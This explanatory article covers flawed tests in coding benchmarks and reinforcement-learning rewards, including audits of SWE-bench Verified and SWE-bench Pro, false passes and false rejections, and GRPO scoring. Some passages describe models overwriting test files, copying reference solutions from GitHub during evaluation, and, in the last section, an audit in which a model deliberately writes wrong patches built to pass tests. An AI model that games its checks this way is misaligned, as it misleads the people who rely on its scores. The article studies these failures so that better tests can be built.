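# Flawed Test Cases in Model Evaluation and Reinforcement Learning

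## How tests score a model's work, in benchmarks and in training

People who build and compare language models usually check whether the models' code works by running tests. A test calls the code with a known input and compares the result with an expected output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with tests attached, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which its answer passes. In training, the model writes many answers, a program runs the same kind of test on them, and the training procedure makes the passing answers more likely.

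Benchmarks and training both depend on correct tests, but the tests are often flawed. A faulty test can reject working code or accept broken code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard measure of coding ability, and a few months later it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor. OpenAI's announcements, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, both give flawed tests as one of the reasons.

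### From a single function to a whole repository

A simple example of the procedure is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each prompt gives a function's name and arguments and describes in English what it should do. The model writes the body, and a grading program runs the completed function in an isolated environment against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each problem also has a known correct solution, called the reference, but the grader does not compare the model's text with it, because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher on a standard measure of text similarity to it than programs that behaved identically.

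They also popularised a way of scoring repeated attempts. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes. To estimate it, one draws n attempts (they used 200), counts the c that pass, and averages over all problems the quantity

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains at least one that passes.

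Much of the dispute about flawed tests concerns a harder kind of task, in which the model has to change an existing project. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 such tasks from the history of twelve Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users there report bugs or request features in "issues", and contributors respond with "pull requests", which are sets of proposed changes that the maintainers may merge into the project. Jimenez and colleagues collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. In each one, the changes to the test files became the test suite, and the rest became the reference solution, known as the gold patch (a patch is a file listing the lines to add and remove).

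Then they ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. A fail-to-pass test fails before the patch and passes after it, and is meant to show that the issue is fixed. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that existing features still work. They dropped tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or whose code would not install or run. They also dropped tasks whose first run produced errors suggesting that the tests relied on names introduced only by the gold patch, since nobody could guess those names. From about 93,000 pull requests, they selected 11,407 candidates and kept 2,294.

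During evaluation, the model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grading program restores the old code, installs it, adds the test files, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. A log parser then reads the printed output and looks up each listed test by name. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test appears with the status "pass"; a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

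Half of the tasks have 51 or more tests that check old behaviour, but only 40% have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the issue is fixed. Contributors wrote these tests to validate one particular change, as OpenAI notes of pull requests in general, not to grade other people's solutions. Even so, the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks that adapt the design to Java and other languages, and to issues that include images.

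### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

SWE-bench scoring is all-or-nothing. A patch that fixes half of the bug, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else, and an attempt that produces no valid patch all score zero, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. Partial credit would score a patch by the fraction of tests it passes, or by a weighted sum of those tests.

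*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced APPS, an early collection of 10,000 coding problems, with both "strict accuracy" (every test must pass) and "test case average" (the mean fraction passed). It argued for including the average because programs often handle ordinary inputs but miss corner cases, so strict accuracy could hide real improvement in weak models. Once models became capable enough, strict accuracy might suffice. Chen and colleagues avoided the average, which they regarded as a way to reduce variance when strict scores were very low.

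The effect of a bad test depends on whether scoring is all-or-nothing or gives partial credit. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an added test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. A bigger suite therefore catches more wrong programs, but it also gives a correct program more chances to fail a faulty test. If a suite has 120 tests, about the SWE-bench average, and each independently fails a correct patch by mistake one time in a thousand, the suite rejects about 11% of correct patches. With partial credit, correct patches would lose only a thousandth of their score on average, but a wrong patch that fails only the one test that matters would get nearly full marks.

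### A worked example: the median

Suppose the task is "return the median of a list". The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, if the length is even, the mean of the two middle values, so the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5. Program A does this correctly. Program B sorts the list but, when the length is even, returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their mean. Program C returns the element at the same position as Program B but doesn't sort the list first. Four tests check each program. Three use lists of odd length. The fourth uses [1, 2, 3, 4], and its author mistakenly gave 3 as the expected answer.

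| Program | [5] → 5 | [3, 1, 2] → 2 | [9, 1, 5, 3, 7] → 5 | [1, 2, 3, 4] → 3 (should be 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B (upper middle element) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| C (does not sort) | pass | fail | pass | pass |

A table like this, with a row for each candidate program and a column for each test, is a pass matrix.

With only the three odd-length tests, A and B pass everything and C does not. B's result is a false pass, a wrong answer that the tests accept (papers usually say "false positive"), because none of the three inputs triggers B's error. With the fourth test added, all-or-nothing scoring accepts only B. The suite now also produces a false rejection ("false negative" in most papers), since it fails the correct program A. Partial credit does not help much, since B gets full marks and A gets three quarters, the same as C, which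 cannot find the median of three unsorted numbers. If the fourth test had expected 2.5, only A would have passed all four.

Youden's index, J, measures how well a test suite separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the share of correct answers that the suite accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Equivalently, J is one minus the rate of false passes minus the rate of false rejections, the form Gupta and Joshi (2026) use in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of these errors in training. A perfect suite has J = 1, and a coin toss or a suite that accepts everything has J = 0. When J is negative, a pass is evidence that the program is wrong. For the three programs here, the odd-length tests give J = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and all four tests give J = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

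The same subtraction works for a single column. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for picking the best of many generated programs, calls the result a test's discriminative power. Tests above zero are informative, tests at zero are uninformative, and tests below zero are misleading. In the table, [3, 1, 2] scores 1/2, the other two odd-length lists score 0 because every program passes them, and the faulty test scores −1. A flawed test is still informative if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do.

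J depends on the model being tested, though. The odd-length tests may be adequate for a model that never makes B's mistake, but they have J = 0 for a model whose only mistake is B's. The definition also assumes that someone has decided what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through a flawed argument is a false pass.

A small rate of false passes adds up over repeated attempts. If a test suite accepts 2% of a model's wrong answers, and the attempts are independent, a model that cannot solve the task has an 87% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

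### The same tests as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the action, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's work and scores it, instead of a human rater or a second model trained to imitate one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the version that made the method popular. One round of training for its R1-Zero model went roughly as follows.

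1. The model received a question and wrote 16 separate answers, called rollouts.
2. A program scored each rollout. For mathematics it compared the final answer with a key, and for competition code it ran a suite of predefined tests. A smaller matter, the required format, also counted towards the reward.
3. The training procedure compared each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
4. An update made the text of above-average rollouts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

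Each step of training covered 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

The comparison within the group is what distinguishes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

that is, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The sign of the advantage decides whether the update reinforces the rollout or discourages it.

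Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 8 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi mention two later variants: Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, and DAPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal. With partial credit, r_i is a fraction and the formula stays the same.

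The formula uses only rewards, so a wrong answer that passes the tests earns the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group. One wrong verdict also shifts the average that the other rollouts are compared with. Training on the three odd-length median tests therefore doesn't favor program A over program B. *DeepSeekMath* makes the general point that training algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable.

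### Where the verdict goes wrong

The first four entries here are the categories OpenAI used to sort the findings of its SWE-bench Pro audit. The others come from wider experience with generated tests and grading systems.

- Tests can be too strict and demand an implementation detail, such as a particular function name, that the prompt never specified.
- Requirements can be missing from the prompt, although the hidden tests enforce them and a competent reader could not infer them.
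- Tests can be too few, so that an incomplete answer passes.
- A misleading prompt can point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.
- A test can contain the wrong expected output, a standing danger when a language model writes the tests.
- An unstable test can change its result with the operating system or the version of Python, while the answer stays the same.
- The program that reads the test results can lose them or attach them to the wrong test.

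A real case similar to the odd-length lists comes from seaborn, a project for drawing statistical charts. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task that asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The only relevant test had values missing from both. One AI-written patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two lengths then differed. It passed because no test had a value missing from x alone.

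Mistakes in reading test results are common. SWE-bench's log parsers are sets of hand-written text patterns, averaging 23 lines of code. In one task from the web framework Django, a test's log entry spanned two lines, and the parser recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. With a better parser, Yu and colleagues found errors in the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

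### Contamination and tampering

Even when every test is sound, a score can mislead if the model saw the task or its solution during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI reports that, for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks, every frontier model it examined could reproduce the gold patch or word-for-word details of the problem statement. Contamination can also hide a flawed test. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around the Django 4.1 release. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed.

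Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Tampering is a different problem, in which the model alters the grader, for instance by overwriting the test files. Gupta and Joshi list such access to the grader as a way for errors to enter training, separate from faulty answer keys, faulty answer extraction and faulty tests. Program B doesn't alter the grader, and the tests it falsely passes ran as written. Adding a test with an even-length list and the correct expected output would catch it. Better tests would not catch a program that rewrites the expected outputs, so preventing that requires denying the model access to the grader.

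## Tests that reject correct code

A contributor who writes tests for a bug fix usually has the fix at hand, so the tests can call its new helper functions by name or check for the exact text it outputs. This does no harm inside the project, because the maintainers merge the code and the tests together and nobody has to write a second solution. But a benchmark uses the tests to grade models that have never seen the fix, and the prompt often doesn't specify the names or text the tests expect. OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors work out many details in long discussions, so the issue text, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

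### Names, features and values missing from the prompt

Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker Pylint, draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The user wants the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable with a string hint. The contributor who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The test file imports that function in its opening lines, so if the function doesn't exist, Python raises an import error and none of the tests in the file run. A patch that draws correct diagrams without defining `get_annotation` therefore fails just as an empty patch would. SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove tasks that depend on names from the original fix, but they missed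 this one.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 instead cover issues that the prompt doesn't mention. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function left it out, for example with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The prompt contains only this report. But the pull request fixed three issues and also made the function work when p is not prime, and its tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

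In February 2026 OpenAI called tests like pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide". By July it had renamed the two categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The SymPy pattern appears in other tasks too. *PAIChecker* (2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 68 whose pull request does not match the issue. In 12 of those, the pull request resolves several issues but the prompt describes only one.

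Smaller details can also sink a correct patch. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django task, django-16667, in which a date widget crashes if someone submits a very large year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch can also stop the crash by handing back what the user entered, which is how the widget treats other impossible dates, but it fails the test. In django-11790 the test compares a stored length limit with the number 255, so it fails a patch that stores the text "255", even though the resulting web page is the same. (Answer checkers in mathematics can make a similar mistake, such as refusing 0.5 when the key has 1/2.)

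Sometimes a model has to disobey the user to pass a test. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4661, the user asks for pylint to follow a standard that puts program data under `~/.local/share`. The merged fix used the cache directory instead, and the test requires it. None of the 30 best public submissions to the benchmark passed this task.

Training data has the same flaw. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues, in which a program's help text leaves out one option. A model acting as judge added the option to the text that the function `usage()` prints, and reported that the help text now showed it. The patch earned a reward of zero because the test requires `usage()` to return the text instead of printing it.

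Tests that don't come from a pull request can also be too strict. SWE-ABS, a project that generates extra tests to catch wrong patches, generated them with reference to the gold patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), its creators inspected the results and found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch in 53 of the 500 Verified tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

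### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of tests that reject correct code. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

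OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked each reported flaw. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which OpenAI describes as serious enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The approximate breakdown by number of tasks is as follows.

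| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce specific implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the prompt | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| All material flaws | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, sometimes or always failed, and false rejections should be most common there. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the full number could be higher. Still, if o3 solves a task consistently, the tests must accept o3's solutions. A flaw in such a task doesn't lower o3's score, though it might lower the score of a model that solves the problem differently.

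Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the prompt and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks whose status was already known, this procedure flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI's sample had an unusually high share of flawed tests.

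A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, because the judges might have flagged tasks as over-strict when they were only hard. But among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, the average pass rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others. Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements it considered unstated, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests on flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed the loosened tests.

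Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the exercise on tasks that neither model had flagged, this time forcing Claude to loosen something. On these tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of them came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% therefore probably includes some wrong patches. If all the patches in the 61% were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, which is best read as an upper limit on how many they lost to strict tests. The same Claude model served as a judge and edited the tests, so the confirmation is less independent than it looks.

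### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

When it dropped SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. The company Scale AI had built it with longer prompts that list requirements and interfaces, which ought to have reduced the guessing. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation. It had proceeded in stages:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken.
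2. Investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the prompt from an ambiguity that the project's conventions would settle. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731).
3. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed a judgment from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. This campaign identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

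OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two results. The agents' flaw categories overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases. This percentage measures agreement on what was wrong with a task, not on whether the task was broken. The engineers assigned multiple categories to a task more often than the agents did.

Some of the flaws were tiny. The Decoder mentions a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt specified one space and the hidden test required two.

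The count could be too low or too high. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no deeper review, so the total leaves out any flaws it missed. It could be too high because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already marked as suspicious, and could eventually read its reasons. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, which makes the findings of other groups more important. In a table by R&D World (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, against 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 from its competitor Anthropic.

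### Outside audits and Scale AI's response

Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 35%. This is close to the engineers' figure, but Aggarwal and Hu had weaker evidence for it than for their SWE-bench Verified result. They had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges flagged good tests, and they did not loosen and rerun the tests.

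The company Datacurve instead measured how often SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on actual patches. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, which gives J = 1 − 0.24 − 0.085, or about 0.68. Random selection avoids the bias towards hard tasks, but 30 tasks is a small sample and the result depends on the judge. Datacurve also makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported corresponding error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

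Scale AI in effect responded by revising the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) were repaired or removed. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but 223 of the 480 changed only in their grading files, for instance to fix scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. OpenAI's estimate is more comparable to the 141 tasks (19%) whose main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated. In another 15, the instructions contradicted the tests.

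One of the engineers' repairs comes close to an experiment, because they changed the instructions and kept the same hidden test. The task is to make vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, vuls has to use the name of its folder instead. Models returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending. The instructions did not mention this, and no earlier configuration had passed. After the engineers added the missing detail, all five systems shown in the paper's example passed.

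The result was similar across 27 repaired instructions. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and after the repairs all frontier systems solved 15 of the 27. Scale also repaired its grading software and tested additional models, so the new wording may not explain every change. But the vuls failures are hard to attribute to a lack of programming ability.

### How a model can score 80.3%

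OpenAI itself noted that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass.

Models can evidently pass many of the broken tasks. Claude Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, so even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed 105 broken ones. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 153 broken ones, or 61% of them. With the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum falls from 105 to 56.

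Part of the explanation is that some broken tests are too lenient. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common choice of main flaw was low coverage, which means an incomplete patch could pass. The agents put 30 tasks (4.1%) in this category. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of these tasks, at least 36 of its passes on broken tasks would still need an explanation on the engineers' figures, and at least 26 on the agents'.

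A model can sometimes pass an over-strict test by happening to make the choice it requires, perhaps because that choice is the most natural one or because similar code in the project makes it too. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed each task that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% for the other tasks. They note that an agent can guess an unstated detail, infer it from the repository or recall it from training.

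A model can also pass by finding the original fix during the test. Scale AI's team reviewed one frontier model's runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that it had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, according to Dan and colleagues. The other 114 make up nearly 16% of the benchmark, more than enough to account for the gap of 36. They do not name the model, so this result doesn't establish how Mythos 5 reached its score.

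R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which means it failed only about 23 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, the model still passed about 60 flawed tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether it guessed, inferred, remembered or looked up what the tests required.

### Why strict tests reward memorised fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, the task whose `edit_only` parameter GPT-5.2 recalled. The model reasoned that the code might predate the parameter, decided to implement the parameter, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

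A model that hasn't memorized the original fix can still pass a sound task by solving the problem, but overly strict tests may reject its correct solution while accepting a copy of the original fix. As a result, a model with more exposure to the benchmark can score higher than an equally capable model with less.

Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not find flawed. One passes none of the 82 flawed tasks, and the other has memorized enough to pass 31 of them. They score 75.2% and 81.4%. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is slightly larger than the benchmark's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Memorization could therefore have produced a rise of that size without any improvement in coding ability, though this example doesn't show that it did.

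How much memorization contributed is uncertain. To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers. This is good evidence that the fix was in the model's training data, but it doesn't show that the model uses the fix when solving the task.

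GPT-5.2 is also an awkward example of a model that benefits from strict tests. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, its submission gained 60 tasks from the looser tests, more than any other in the top 30. Even if it remembered some details, it apparently still failed many tasks because of requirements it couldn't have known. They propose testing for memory more directly by asking models for the unstated details, first with only the issue text and then with access to the repository, and comparing models with different release dates. A detail that a model can produce without the repository is more likely to come from memory or a lucky guess.

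## Tests that accept wrong code

A false pass is harder to notice than a false rejection, since few people investigate a task that a model has apparently solved.

One HumanEval problem requires a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in order on HumanEval's short inputs, so the program passed, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

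### Enlarging HumanEval's tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe tests that accept wrong code in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* and present EvalPlus, a system for enlarging test suites. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT read the reference solution and wrote about 30 test inputs. A program then produced up to 1,000 more by making small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. By their count, the average number of tests per task rose about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.1.

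Scores fell for almost every model. With one answer per task, GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, had been slightly behind ChatGPT, but on the larger suite it scored 67.1%, a lead of about six tasks. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports a similar decline for later reasoning models as the number of tests grows. UTBoost and SWE-ABS have since added tests to SWE-bench that reject some previously accepted patches.

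The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the enlarged suite to about 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. They compared several ways of choosing the tests. When they kept just enough to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original result. It scored 78.7% when they kept tests that other models' wrong programs had failed. This is probably because tests that run every branch of a correct program can still miss cases that another program doesn't handle.

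A big suite can also test the same case many times. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) notes that a high average number of tests doesn't make them exhaustive, partly because some cover similar cases. In the median example, program B would still pass a thousand more tests that use lists of odd length. For AlphaCode's dataset, extra tests and filtering reduced the estimated rate of false passes from 62% to 4%.

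EvalPlus depends on the reference solution being right, because any mistake in it becomes a wrong expected output. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

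### Contest problems and the LiveCodeBench Pro dispute

In programming contests, a correct answer that takes too long counts as wrong, so the tests need some very large inputs, which are hard to copy. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that Codeforces, a popular contest site, doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. A benchmark built from the visible tests therefore tends to accept slow programs, and many problems in the AlphaCode dataset still accepted them after extra tests were added.

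In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the weak tests they had criticised in an earlier benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other major contests. Before these contests, expert testers typically try wrong and slow programs against the tests until none they know of passes. Zheng and colleagues also required the full test set to be available after the contest, so that models would face the same rules as people.

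The dispute is about whether users of the benchmark get the Codeforces tests. A critic who examined the public test files reported that they differ completely from the Codeforces tests and let some wrong solutions pass. The critic acknowledged that the official leaderboard might still use the Codeforces tests. If so, the benchmark's authors could be right about their own scores, while anyone who runs the public version gets scores from different tests.

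At least one widely available version, Inspect Evals' ready-to-run *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, uses the separate files of released test data and judges programs on the user's own machine. It skips missing test cases, and the released data has none for the third quarter of 2025. So two scores published under the name LiveCodeBench Pro may come from different tests.

It is unclear how much this changes the scores. GPT-4.1 mini scored 28.1% on 89 easy problems in the Inspect Evals version and 28.2% on the easy problems in the original paper. The similar scores are reassuring, but the problems may not be the same, and the first score has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. A weak model's results on easy problems are also unlikely to show whether the tests catch clever programs that are too slow.

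Substitute tests can often disagree with official ones. *AutoCode* (2025), which presents a system for generating contest tests, reports that the system's verdicts matched the official ones more than 91% of the time on 7,538 problems, compared with 72% to 81% for earlier methods. These figures count both wrong programs accepted and correct programs rejected as disagreements, so they don't show how many wrong programs each method accepted.

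Official tests can also accept wrong code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two programs that got full marks from the USA Computing Olympiad and later failed on new inputs. In one, a loop's running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical items. The official tests evidently had no group big enough to make the loop too slow. With all 200,000 items in one group, it needed 40 billion steps.

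### Patches that only stop the crash

Security bug reports often include a proof of concept, which is an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks for security patches accept a patch if this input no longer causes a crash, and some also require that the project's existing tests still pass. But a patch can stop the crash without making the program do what it should.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how tests can accept a wrong patch. PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the code treated the endpoints as text. PHP's maintainers corrected the faulty check. Another possible patch raises an error just before the crash if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the second also raises an error for `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by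 converting the text "0" to a number. Only a test that the maintainers added with their fix catches this.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 such bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they took the tests that the maintainers had added or changed with the fix. They then had three Claude models repair the bugs and graded the patches in several ways.

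| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' tests for the fix passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

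In another experiment, Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the crash-triggering program that would be used to check its patch for each of the 62 Go bugs. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

Some of the 33 failed patches may still be correct, because the maintainers' tests, like SWE-bench's, may reject valid fixes that differ from the original. Le and colleagues confirmed that the original fix passes, but this doesn't show that the tests accept other valid fixes. The 33 patches are therefore only suspected false passes.

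The same doubt applies to high scores on other security benchmarks. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 C/C++ tasks in SEC-bench, but cautions that the agent may have memorised the published fixes or merely suppressed the crash that the benchmark checks for.

Sometimes the tests leave out a whole requirement, such as security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 186 tasks in which a careless solution could create a vulnerability. Of the solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. Anyone who installed the code because it passed those tests would have been misled, although the agents arguably did what the prompt asked, since the task descriptions gave no security guidance.

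### Searching for wrong patches that pass

These researchers all examined programs that people or models had written to solve the task. Another way to measure weak tests is to have a model write wrong patches on purpose and count the tasks whose tests accept one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The procedure below is from the November 2026 version.

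1. The attacking model reads the issue and the fail-to-pass tests, along with an excerpt from the start of the gold patch (30 lines at most). It then writes up to three patches meant to pass while leaving the issue unsolved.
2. The SWE-bench grading program runs the patches in which the attacker has enough confidence.
3. A text comparison removes passing patches that are the same as the gold patch apart from trivial differences.
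4. For each task with patches left over, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs on both the gold patch and the attacker's patches. If the results differ on any input, the task counts as accepting a wrong patch.

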